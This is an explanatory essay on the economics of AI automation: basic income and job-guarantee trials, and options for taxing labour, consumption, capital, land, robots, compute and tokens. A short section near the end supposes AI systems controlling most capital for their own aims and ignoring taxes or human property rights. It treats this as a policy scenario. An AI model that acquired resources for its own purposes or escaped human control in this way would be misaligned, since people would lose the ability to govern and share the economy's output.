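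A job guarantee also conflicts with the liberal principle that the state shouldn't favour one idea of a good life over another. It pays people to file papers but not to look after a parent at home. Susskind thinks the state will find it hard to stay neutral when there isn't enough work, because neutrality relies on people being able to choose among jobs. People who receive an unconditional payment could still work for its own sake if somebody wanted their help. Korinek and Juelfs therefore favour unconditional payments in the long run, though they think governments may need to support jobs during the transition, while people find other sources of purpose.

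A subsidy can also correct workers' incentives when they choose between kinds of job. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, model an economy with office and manual workers. They conclude that the government should tax AI and subsidise manual work once AI has lowered office pay enough for office workers to consider manual jobs. A basic income doesn't change this conclusion, because an equal payment to everyone doesn't alter the relative rewards of the two kinds of work.

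### The reward for learning a skill

Sharing can weaken the incentive to learn even if nobody taxes the higher wage. Suppose a course raises a worker's wage from 1 to 1.5. With no machine income, she works as long as before and consumes 50% more. With a machine income of 1, the course is worth as much to her as a 20% rise in consumption. With a machine income of 10, it is worth only as much as a 0.6% rise, because she is already rich and would rarely use the skill. She might still learn for pleasure, but she probably wouldn't learn to repair power lines.

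Taxing wages to fund the payment weakens the reason to work further. Daruich and Fernández (2022), in *Universal Basic Income*, simulate an American economy in which every adult receives the equivalent of $1,000 a month in 2020 money, funded by higher taxes on work. People immediately work less. Parents also invest less in their children's skills, fewer people go to college, and the stock of capital shrinks. In the long run, GDP is almost 20% lower. The welfare loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption for people who are adults when the payments begin, and 22% for later generations.

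The model assumes that parents respond to lower rewards for skill. When Daruich and Fernández hold children's skills constant, the long-run loss of welfare halves. They note that two similar models without this link between generations found long-run gains, though those models also used consumption taxes. When they switch to a consumption tax, people gain on average, but this is because the tax discourages work less, not because of the basic income. Making jobs riskier, as automation might, reduces the losses without removing them. None of these versions includes an economy in which machines earn most of the income, so the results apply mainly to a basic income that begins too early, before machines reach that point.

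Hansak (2023), in *Quantifying the Effects of Basic Income Programs in the Presence of Automation*, models an economy where companies can choose to use robots, but only for jobs that don't require a degree. A basic income makes a degree less worthwhile, so more people look for jobs that robots could do. Unemployed people also search harder, because they no longer lose all their benefits when they find work. Companies therefore hire more people and buy fewer robots. Employment rises, but output and average consumption fall. Most people alive when the payments begin would vote for them, but most workers would prefer to be born into an economy without them.

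This contradicts the common fear that a basic income would make workers demand higher pay and so speed up automation. But Hansak's model assumes that a degree protects workers from being replaced by machines. That assumption seems less safe now that AI agents can write software and do physics calculations. If machines took over graduate jobs first, a basic income that discouraged people from getting degrees might do less harm.

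### While the economy still needs people

The town that produces medical treatments from testing and nursing shows why timing matters. With 900 machines that can only test and 100 nurses, it produces 180 treatments an hour, and the machines earn 10% of the income. If the nurses shared that income, they would work about 5% less, and the town would produce about 5% fewer treatments. The machines don't earn nearly enough to pay each nurse a second full wage, so the town would have to tax the nurses to fund their own payments, much like the pool of 100 people. Even if the money came from outside the town, hours would fall by 38% and the town would produce only 116 treatments.

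Once the machines can also nurse, the income they generate is enough to pay each person nine times the wage. People then work almost 90% less, but treatments fall by only 9%, from 500 to about 455. The same payment would have severely harmed the town a few years earlier.

The transition could be difficult. Jackson and Kanik calculate how heavily a government would have to tax complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, to keep the workers whom AI replaces on their old wage. This tax rises and then falls as AI improves, so it is highest partway through the transition, when the economy still relies on the people who pay it. The transition could also be long. Marinescu doesn't expect machines to do most in-person jobs at a reasonable cost in the medium run, which means many office workers may have to move to physical work.

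Korinek and Juelfs point out that unconditional payments can also raise wages by making labour scarcer if people work less. This doesn't happen where the cost of a machine already caps pay, because employers would use more machines instead.

One proposal is to start a modest basic income now and tie it to the growth of income from sources other than work. In a town where only people could nurse, the payment would stay small. It would grow quickly once machines could nurse too, so nobody would have to predict when that would happen. But that income includes rent and monopoly profits, which can grow while the economy still needs nurses. A country could therefore raise the payment too early because its landlords were getting richer.

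## How people behave when given money without work

Most people who receive money without having to work for it keep their jobs. Since 1968, governments, charities and researchers have made regular payments to tens of thousands of people. The better trials compared them with similar people who received little or nothing. Recipients in rich countries typically worked an hour or two less each week, and several trials found no change. Lottery winners cut back on work more than these recipients did.

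But most adults around these people still had jobs, and recipients in the trials knew when the money would stop. Applying the results to full automation means assuming that people would respond similarly to a permanent payment in a society where few people work.

### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1982 the US government sponsored four experiments with a negative income tax, and Canada ran a similar one in Manitoba. A family with no earnings received a guaranteed sum, which shrank as its earnings rose. Under the typical terms given in *The negative income tax* (1981), the guarantee was close to the poverty line, which was $6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977, and the payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned. With a guarantee of $6,191, a family earning $8,000 would have received $2,191, and one earning $12,382 or more would have received nothing.

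*A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings* (Robins, 1985) combined the results of the four American experiments. Husbands reduced their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks, and wives and women heading a household alone by about three. That was 5% of husbands' hours but 21% of wives', because wives had worked much less to begin with. These figures include both the income effect and the substitution effect, since the payment shrank as earnings rose, halving the reward for an extra hour of work.

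The experiments also had serious faults. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) lists errors in the random selection, participants who dropped out and families who misreported their income. Families had a reason to hide earnings, and doing so would have made the fall in work look larger than it was. In New Jersey, the group receiving payments shrank from 1,216 people to fewer than 1,000, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024).

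Correcting the faults in these experiments can make the estimated drop in work larger. A reanalysis by Riddell found that the groups in Gary and Seattle weren't comparable, but that people in New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba cut their work far more than earlier estimates had shown. People in Manitoba also became happier, did more around the house and spent more time with others.

### A thousand dollars a month

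The research organisation OpenResearch ran a cleaner test of the income effect. From November 2020, two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people, assigned at random, received $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their household income averaged $29,900 before the study, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

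Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. They were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in work, and their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 (roughly 5%) a year lower. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Incomes rose in both groups over the three years, but by less among recipients.

Most of the fall in hours came from recipients who had no job for part of the time. Few stayed in work and cut their weekly hours, perhaps because low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours. Recipients' spells out of work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months.

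Participants also recorded their days in a phone app. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and some of it on travel. They spent no more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills. More of them said they wanted to start a business, but the number who started one hardly changed. People in their twenties may have studied more, but the evidence was too weak to be sure.

The jobs that recipients found were no better than the comparison group's, though supporters of cash payments often hope that recipients will hold out for better ones. Recipients were more likely to look for work, but they sent fewer applications. Their hourly pay was 11 cents lower than the comparison group's, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than 60 cents. Before publishing, they asked academic economists to predict the results. On average, the economists came close on hours worked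 but wrongly expected higher wages and less searching for work.

### Germany and Finland

A German trial found that monthly payments had no effect on whether people had a job, which seems at first to contradict the American trial. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 1,580 others. Everyone was between 21 and 40 and lived alone, and nobody was unemployed at the start.

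But recipients reported working 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, almost the same difference as in the United States. With only 107 recipients, this difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial's data are also consistent with a fall in employment of up to 5 percentage points, which is larger than the American estimate. The two results are therefore compatible, even though one team reported a moderate fall in work and the other almost none.

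Some German recipients moved from full-time to part-time jobs instead of leaving work. Recipients also applied for fewer jobs, about one every six months, compared with one and a half in the other group. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that the government lost €94 a month in taxes and social insurance contributions per recipient, or nearly 8 cents for each euro paid out, though this too is statistically uncertain.

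Finland ran a different kind of experiment in 2017 and 2018. The government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as the unemployment benefits it replaced, but they could keep the money if they found a job. For a job paying €2,000 a month, this cut the share of pay lost to taxes and reduced benefits from 66% to 43%.

This better reward for working made little difference to how much people worked. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that recipients worked 1.5 days more in the first year than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and the difference could have been due to chance. They worked 6.6 days more in the second year, but by then the government had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits, which affected the comparison group more. Many participants had been out of work for a long time, and a third had only a basic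 education, so employers may not have wanted to hire them, whatever the tax rate on their earnings.

Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho (2025) report in *Health effects of cash transfers* that recipients no longer had to look for work, yet most kept claiming some unemployment benefits and accepted the obligations that came with them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what people do when they have extra income and don't have to look for work at all.

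### Alaska, Kenya and lottery winners

Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 ($1,606 in 2019). Jones and Marinescu (2022), as cited by Bernhard and colleagues, found that it had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is valuable evidence because it is universal and permanent, but it is too small to live on. Residents also spend more in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and this extra demand for workers could hide a small fall in people's willingness to work.

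In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for 12 years. Banerjee and others (2023) found that after about two years people were working as much as before, though many had moved from paid jobs to their own small businesses. Poor villagers often lack the money to buy stock or tools, so cash can make their work more productive. That effect would matter much less in a rich country where machines do most of the work.

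Lottery winners come closest to receiving a large and permanent income. Daruich and Fernández compare two studies of them. For every $100 won, yearly earnings fell by $2.34 in the United States and by $1.31 in Sweden. To compare this with a monthly payment, we have to assume how quickly winners spend the money. A 50-year-old who spread $100 evenly until age 80, at 2.5% interest, could spend about $4.60 a year. American winners would then earn about 50 cents less for each dollar of winnings they spent.

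| Who received the money | Form of payment | Earnings lost per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Germans living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | About 10 cents |
| Low-income Americans | $1,000 a month for three years | 16 cents |
| The same Americans, counting their households | $1,000 a month for three years | 29 cents |
| Swedish lottery winners | Lump sum | About 30 cents |
| American lottery winners | Lump sum | About 50 cents |

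These figures are rough. The German one could be anything from a small gain to a loss of about 25 cents per dollar. The Swedish researchers, Cesarini and others (2017), put the loss over a winner's lifetime at only 4 to 17 cents per dollar, partly because retired winners have no earnings left to lose. The negative income tax doesn't fit in the table because the payment depended on earnings. As a rough guide, if a husband who earned all of his family's $8,000 worked two weeks less, the loss would be about 13 cents per dollar of payment.

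### Why the results differ

Income probably explains part of the difference between lottery winners and other recipients. Vivalt and colleagues found that people above the poverty line cut their work more than those below it, and the American lottery study also found a stronger response among richer winners. If this pattern continues at higher incomes, people in a very rich economy would respond more strongly than most people in these trials.

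The length of the payments also matters. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that, under the standard theory of saving, a 30-year-old should use only about 10% of a three-year payment while it lasts and save the rest. Participants saved almost nothing. But they did prepare for the payments to end. In both the American and the German trial, the gap in work between recipients and the control group grew at first and narrowed as the last payment approached. People who expect to need a job in three years have a reason to keep the one they have.

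Most American pilots have been smaller. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 of them between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the share in work rose by a simple average of 0.8 percentage points. That average doesn't outweigh the OpenResearch result, because it gives a trial with 50 recipients as much weight as one with 1,000. Smaller payments are also less likely to have a visible effect. Neither $400 a month for nine months in Chelsea, Massachusetts, nor $333 a month for new mothers in four cities changed employment.

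The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, goes further in its memo *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), concluding that cash strengthens employment. The memo reports substantial rises in full-time work in nearly 60% of programmes. But some of its evidence comes from participants' own accounts, without a randomised comparison group. Without such a group, the OpenResearch study would have shown recipients' incomes rising, but not that the payments slowed the rise.

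### What a trial can't test

No trial has paid people enough to show what would happen if income from machines far exceeded wages. Late in the OpenResearch study, household income in the comparison group averaged about $48,500. If a household with that income gave up 29 cents of earnings for each dollar it received, it would not stop working until the payment reached about $167,000 a year, nearly 15 times the trial's payment. Nobody knows whether people would keep giving up earnings at the same rate as payments grew that large.

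The payment in the trial was worth about 24% of the comparison group's household income. Korinek and Lockwood's model predicts that a permanent payment of that size would cut hours by about 11%, but households in the trial cut theirs by 5% or 6%. The model may overstate how much people value leisure, or a permanent payment may have about twice the effect of a temporary one. The trial can't show which explanation is right.

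Trials also leave wages unchanged, because 107 recipients are too few to affect pay in a country of more than 80 million people. If everyone received the payments, employers might have to raise pay to attract staff. Bernhard and colleagues show that employers could also offer less, because someone with a basic income might accept lower pay for a pleasant job close to home. German recipients didn't change the lowest wage they said they would accept, but they were bargaining in a labour market where almost nobody else had a basic income.

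Norms about work might also change under a universal payment. People enjoy free time more when their friends are free too, and they may feel less embarrassed about not having a job if their neighbours don't have one either. Both effects would make people work less than they do in a trial. After a few years of extra money, recipients in the OpenResearch study had come to value work more and to think worse of people who didn't work, though the people around them still had to earn a living.

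### Who pays for a permanent income

Trials also leave out the taxes that would pay for a permanent basic income of $1,000 a month. Daruich and Fernández's model includes them and predicts that GDP would fall by almost 20%. That fall doesn't come from assuming that people are unusually lazy. When the model's simulated households win lottery prizes, their yearly earnings fall by $1.92 to $2.20 for every $100 won, which is between the Swedish and American results.

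The much larger losses come mainly from how the government raises the money. The payments cost 18% of GDP at first and about 22% once the economy has shrunk, and taxes on work have to cover it all. The average tax on an extra dollar of earnings rises by 29 percentage points immediately and by another 6 over time. Someone who used to keep 70 cents of that dollar would eventually keep about 35.

In the long run, hours worked fall by 17% among graduates and by 23% among people without a degree. The country's capital shrinks by 27%, which accounts for half the fall in GDP. Only about a quarter of adults would support the policy when it begins. However, the payments greatly reduce inequality, and the chance that a child born into the poorest fifth leaves it rises from 66% to 69%.

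Recipients in the trials faced no such tax, because donors or taxpayers elsewhere provided the money. Under full automation, workers might not face it either. Growiec and colleagues favour a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. This would remove the extra tax on work that causes much of the fall in hours. But the loss of capital in the model would remain a concern if taxes on capital discouraged people from building machines.

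### Whether people need work

Free money made people healthier or happier in several trials, but the gains didn't always last. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a large but short-lived reduction in stress among OpenResearch's recipients. The recipients were also happier in the first year, but by the second they were no longer significantly happier than the comparison group. In Germany, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients had better mental health and were more satisfied with their lives. They gave nearly 8% of the money to charity, family and friends.

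Finnish recipients used 8% to 11% less medication for mental health problems. Hämäläinen and colleagues attribute this mainly to a rise in average income, because some old benefits overlapped with the new payments and people who found work kept the €560. In *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health*, Hiilamo and Oberndorfer (2025) found no group that benefited more than the others. Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues report in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* that recipients' outcomes largely returned to those of the comparison group after the experiment ended.

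These trials can't show whether people need work, because most of the American and German recipients had jobs and the Finns were unemployed from the start. Comparing people who are out of work for different reasons is more useful.

Much of the harm of unemployment seems to depend on what other people expect. Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy if their partner or many others in their region were also out of work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed Germans into retirement and found that the long-term unemployed became markedly more satisfied with life when they retired, although their daily lives hardly changed, while people who retired from a job showed no such increase. Retirement gave the unemployed no work and little extra money, but they were no longer expected to have a job.

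Work can offer more than status. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) discusses a recent job guarantee in Marienthal, the Austrian village whose mill closed in the Depression. The programme offered work to the long-term unemployed. Kasy and Lehner, who evaluated it, found that participants gained a daily routine and more social contact as well as income and status. A club or a course might provide routine and contact without paid work, but the trial didn't test any such alternative.

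People who inherit or win money can choose whether to work. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen (1993) found that Americans who inherited more than about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who inherited less than $25,000, though most of those with the larger inheritances still kept working. A study of Swedish lottery winners found lasting gains in life satisfaction, so a large income without work doesn't seem to make people miserable, at least if they can keep their jobs.

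Retirees are probably the best guide to how people would behave if full automation came with a secure payment for everyone. They have a reliable income, nobody expects them to look for work, and most of their peers are in the same position. The unemployed are a better guide to the transition, when some people have lost their jobs while their neighbours still have theirs, or to a system in which people must keep proving they need help.

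However, retirees can look back on a career, and many feel that they earned their pension. A 20-year-old who never expected to have a job would be more like an heir. Studies of inheritance mostly measure whether heirs work, not whether those who don't are content. Even heirs who never work also live in a society that still needs other people to work.

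## Taxing machine output without stopping investment

The US federal government raises about three quarters of its tax revenue from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If machines earned most of the income, a government that wanted to share it out would have to tax something other than labour, without discouraging people from building machines.

Raising the tax on wages wouldn't be enough. Let α be capital's share of income, so that labour's share is 1 − α, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when a tax lowers their pay. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

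(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

The table uses an ε of 0.5.

| Capital's share of income | Wage tax that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 71% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

American taxes of all kinds raise about 25% of GDP. No wage tax could raise that much once capital receives more than 71% of income. This estimate assumes that hourly pay rises when people work less, which increases the revenue from the tax. If pay can't rise above the cost of a machine that does the same work, a wage tax would raise even less.

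Tax revenue could grow even as its share of output falls. If output grew tenfold while capital's share rose to 90%, maximum revenue would be about twice what it was at the start. That might pay for today's schools and hospitals, but over 90% of output could not be collected as tax.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead, because they don't penalise saving. Someone with $100 to invest at 10% a year can spend $100 now or about $1,745 in 30 years. A 50% tax on investment income cuts the yearly return to 5% and the later sum to $432, but someone who spends the $100 now pays nothing. A sales tax that doubles all prices halves what the money buys at either time, so saving is as worthwhile as before.

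A constant sales tax works like a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 25% sales tax is equivalent to taking 20% of both. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government could replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes, among other things, that everyone can borrow freely and that each person's earning power stays the same for life.

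Americans consume about two thirds of national income, so a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to raise all of today's revenue. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers such a tax less radical than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households.

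Critics often object that consumption taxes hit the poor hardest, because the rich save more of their income. A government can avoid this by taxing each person's income minus net saving, at rates that rise with the amount spent. Evasion is harder to prevent, and a high tax also pushes people towards activities that the government can't tax, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher.

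These problems limit how high the tax can be. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without wages, the best policy is to raise the tax rate towards infinity, until equal payments from the government determine what everybody can buy. If there is a practical limit on the rate, they find that some tax on capital income is also worthwhile. A small initial tax on capital barely affects saving but moves money from rich to poor.

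Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving. But they object that it does nothing to stop a few people from eventually owning all the capital. A billionaire who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax until somebody spends the money, and that may never happen.

### Profits, risk and inventors

Rent is a better target than the normal return, because investors would build even without the rent. A cash-flow tax can collect part of it without anyone having to work out which profits are rent. Companies deduct the whole cost of an investment at once, but they can't deduct interest on loans. At a rate of 50%, the owners of the earlier data centre, which cost $100 million and earns $12 million a year, save $50 million through the deduction and then pay $6 million a year in tax. They keep $6 million a year on the $50 million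 they put in, the same 12% return as before. If the data centre earned only $5 million a year, their return would be 5% with or without the tax. The government in effect becomes a half-owner, so any investment worth making without the tax is still worth making with it.

This works only if the government shares losses as well as gains. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion trying to invent a better robot. One succeeds and earns $12 billion, while the others earn nothing. The winner seems to have $11 billion of rent, but the ten companies together have made only $2 billion. If the government takes half of the winner's gain and ignores the losers, the group loses $3.5 billion, and nobody tries next time. If it also refunds half of each loser's costs, it collects $1 billion overall and the gamble is still profitable. Korinek and Lockwood warn that such refunds are hard to arrange, and that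 high profits are often a reward for risk or for earlier investment.

Trammell and Patel think incentives for inventors will matter less under full automation, because society will no longer need to reward people for hard work and entrepreneurship. But AIs doing research would still use compute, and someone would have to pay for it before knowing whether the research will succeed. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If that is right, a tax that deters a successful invention costs everyone else far more than it collects.

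Profit taxes may also raise too little when people first need the money. Jackson and Kanik model an AI monopoly whose profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it replaces. A tax on those profits can't compensate the workers until AI becomes more productive, so the government also has to tax the engineers and others whose pay AI has raised. Similarly, Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no US federal corporate income tax because they don't yet make a profit.

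### Land

Land is the classic source of rent. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, and landlords can't move their land abroad. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and a tax can't take more than all of the rent, because then nobody would want to own the land. City land would add to the total, but much of its value comes from the people and businesses nearby, and they might move.

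However, the land tax base would grow if land became scarce. In the version of Barnett's argument where land is hard to replace (σ of 0.5), a tenfold increase in labour and capital raises land's share of income from 5% to 34%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 84%. A land tax would therefore raise a great deal of revenue in the case where scarcity hurt wages most, but little if machines never ran short of space or minerals.

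It isn't always clear what counts as land. The price of a farm includes its irrigation system, and a heavy tax on the total would discourage irrigation. Companies find more rare earth deposits when they spend money on exploration, so the known supply isn't fixed. Energy is easier to measure because the meters already exist, and Growiec and colleagues list this among the advantages of an energy tax. But people have to build power stations, so a tax on energy, unlike a tax on land, can reduce supply.

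### Taxing capital despite the cost

Taxing the normal return does the most harm when machines can build more machines. If machines earn 20% a year and their owners reinvest all of it, the stock of machines is 237 times as large after 30 years. If a tax takes a quarter of the return each year and people spend the revenue, the stock grows by 15% a year and is 66 times as large after 30 years. Today the damage is limited because new machines need workers, who are in limited supply, and growth depends mainly on better technology. A capital tax can therefore leave a country permanently poorer, but in most models it doesn't permanently slow growth.

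Trammell and Patel expect this loss but still favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, because they see no other way to stop wealth from concentrating. They also want economic power spread widely, and only redistributing capital itself would do that. They argue that if people didn't care who held such power, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People tend to care less about what their heirs will spend than about what they will spend themselves, and about half of what people leave is money they would have used if they had lived as long as they planned. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less. They also suggest requiring people to spend at a minimum rate, as the United States requires of charitable foundations. If the government confiscated any shortfall, this would amount to a 100%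 tax on saving above some level.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that workers could end up paying the tax on capital. In the standard growth model, people save only if they expect a certain return after tax. A tax makes them save less until capital is scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less.

The effect can be large. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. Savers require a 5% return after tax, and for simplicity capital doesn't wear out. With a 50% tax on capital income, capital has to earn 10% before tax, and it reaches that return only after the capital stock has shrunk by 68%.

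| | No tax | 50% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 63 |
| Wages | 60 | 38 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 13 |
| Wages plus revenue | 60 | 50 |

Workers are worse off even if they receive all the tax revenue. Albrecht adds that capital shrinks even more if machines can easily replace workers, the situation that worries Trammell and Patel. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but not from saving less.

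The table shows where the economy ends up, a point it could take decades to reach. Workers would gain at first, while the existing machines were still running. The result depends on savers refusing to accept a return below 5%. If some would save for a lower return, as people with more money than they can spend might, owners would bear more of the tax.

The argument about wages no longer applies under full automation. In Restrepo's model, pay then stays the same however much compute there is, so a tax that slowed the growth of compute wouldn't lower wages, although it would eventually shrink the revenue available to share. Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades before full automation, when workers still need more machines to earn more. A country that introduced Trammell and Patel's tax too early could therefore hold down the wages of the people it meant to help.

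### AI that keeps what it earns

Korinek and Lockwood also describe a later stage in which even consumption taxes fail. AI systems might control most of the capital and use its output for their own purposes, such as building more data centres. People would then consume only a small part of what the economy produced. Much the same would happen if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest.

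The government would then have to tax capital, including its normal return. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting something that is still growing, because whatever people take this year can't grow for next year. With log utility, the best yearly tax is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4%.

This tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not only its income. Suppose capital worth 100 has grown to 120 over a year, after the AI's spending on its own aims. A 4% tax takes 4.8, about a quarter of the year's growth, and leaves 115.2. The rate stays at 4% however productive the AI is and whatever its aims. If people cared more about having a steady income, the best rate in this example would be about 11%. An 11% tax would raise more than twice as much in the first year, but after about 14 years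 the 4% tax would raise more each year.

Weinzierl divides this stage into two cases. If people still controlled the AI, he wouldn't worry much about taxing capital, because output would be so abundant that losing some investment would hardly matter. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, contrary to the theory. Weinzierl thinks this is partly because such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, and that the case for them would be stronger if a few owners of AI had become immensely rich.

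He doubts that taxing AI would mean anything if people didn't control it, because the AI would have no reason to allow the tax. Korinek and Lockwood's formula assumes that somebody can enforce the tax. Growiec and colleagues leave out the case in which AI ignores human property rights, because no redistributive policy would work in that case.

### Capital that moves abroad

A single country that taxes capital may lose it, because companies can build their next factory elsewhere even if they rarely move an existing one. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and all new investment goes to the other country, that country will have twice as much capital as the first in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Capital also shifts faster when it becomes obsolete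 quickly. AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, so a company that stopped replacing them would have only about a third of their value left in the country after three years.

Full automation would also remove one of the main reasons for companies to stay in a country that taxes them. Factories now need skilled workers, who live in particular places, but robots could run a factory almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. American states already compete for data centres by offering them exemptions from sales and property taxes.

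Governments can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel fear that such threats would no longer work if growth depended on capital alone, because a haven that attracted most of the world's machines could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

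Governments could instead charge companies before they build. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Larsen and others (2026) for countries to agree on a cap on robots and compute, and to auction permits for them. Avoiding payment for a permit would be harder than moving profits abroad, but the cap would still require international agreement. Consumption taxes need less cooperation because they depend on where the customer lives, not where the machine is.

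### Robots, compute and tokens

Most proposals to tax AI would tax something more visible than capital or consumption. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. Other proposals would tax robots, or the chips and data centres that supply compute. Korinek and Lockwood sort these ideas by whether the tax falls on something people consume or something companies use to produce.

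| Tax | What it falls on | What it discourages | When theory supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or operating a robot | Automation, even where it saves resources | While displaced workers can't change occupation, or once AI absorbs most output |
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Building AI capacity | Mainly once AI absorbs most output |
| Token tax on consumers | AI services that people buy for themselves | Buying AI services instead of other things | While people consume most output |
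| Token tax on businesses | AI that companies use in production | Using AI where it is cheaper | To slow the replacement of workers |

Taxes on production waste resources in a way that taxes on consumption don't. Suppose a machine can do a job for $19 an hour and a worker for $20. A robot tax of $2 an hour makes the company choose the worker, so the job costs $1 an hour more than necessary and the government collects nothing. A token tax on businesses can also pile up, because each company in a supply chain passes its tax on to the next. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use for as long as people consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. Anthropic stands to gain from such an exemption but had no say in the analysis.

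A robot tax can be worth the waste if the government has no better way to help workers who lose out. It supports routine workers' pay, so the government needs to redistribute less through income tax, which discourages work. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that it makes sense to tax robots while routine workers who are too old to retrain still have jobs, but not after they retire. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning put the best tax at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, and show that it may fall as automation spreads. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), Thuemmel calculates that the gains for the United States are small and become negligible as robots get cheaper.

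These results support a modest tax during the transition, but not one that could replace the tax on wages. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) suggest that taxing robots could also encourage inventors to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. But they find that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

Token taxes have a different weakness. Growiec and colleagues divide the income from AI between software and the hardware that runs it. Once software can do every essential task, companies can copy it onto as many machines as they have, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all the income. Software's share falls toward zero, and a tax on it eventually raises almost nothing compared with the size of the economy. The same happens if some essential tasks still need people, because people are then the scarce input.

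This criticism applies best to a tax on software alone. The price of a token also covers chip time, so a tax on the full price would collect some of the income from hardware. But a company that ran its own models on its own chips wouldn't need to buy tokens. To tax that use, a government would have to estimate its value or tax the chips directly.

### Bills and proposals in 2026

American tax law currently favours investment in AI. According to Ramzanali, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Companies can write off much of their equipment faster than it wears out, as they could under a cash-flow tax. But they can also deduct interest, and Korinek and Lockwood note that the combination can turn the tax on debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Ending the subsidy would be less drastic than a new tax on compute. In August 2026, Senator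 Ron Wyden proposed limiting tax benefits for new data centres and introducing a new excise tax.

Other members of Congress have proposed taxing tokens or computing directly. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts", according to a co-sponsor quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. The revenue would pay for work such as building homes and caring for children, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Bill Gates, who suggested taxing robots in 2017, now supports a token tax too, as TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reports.

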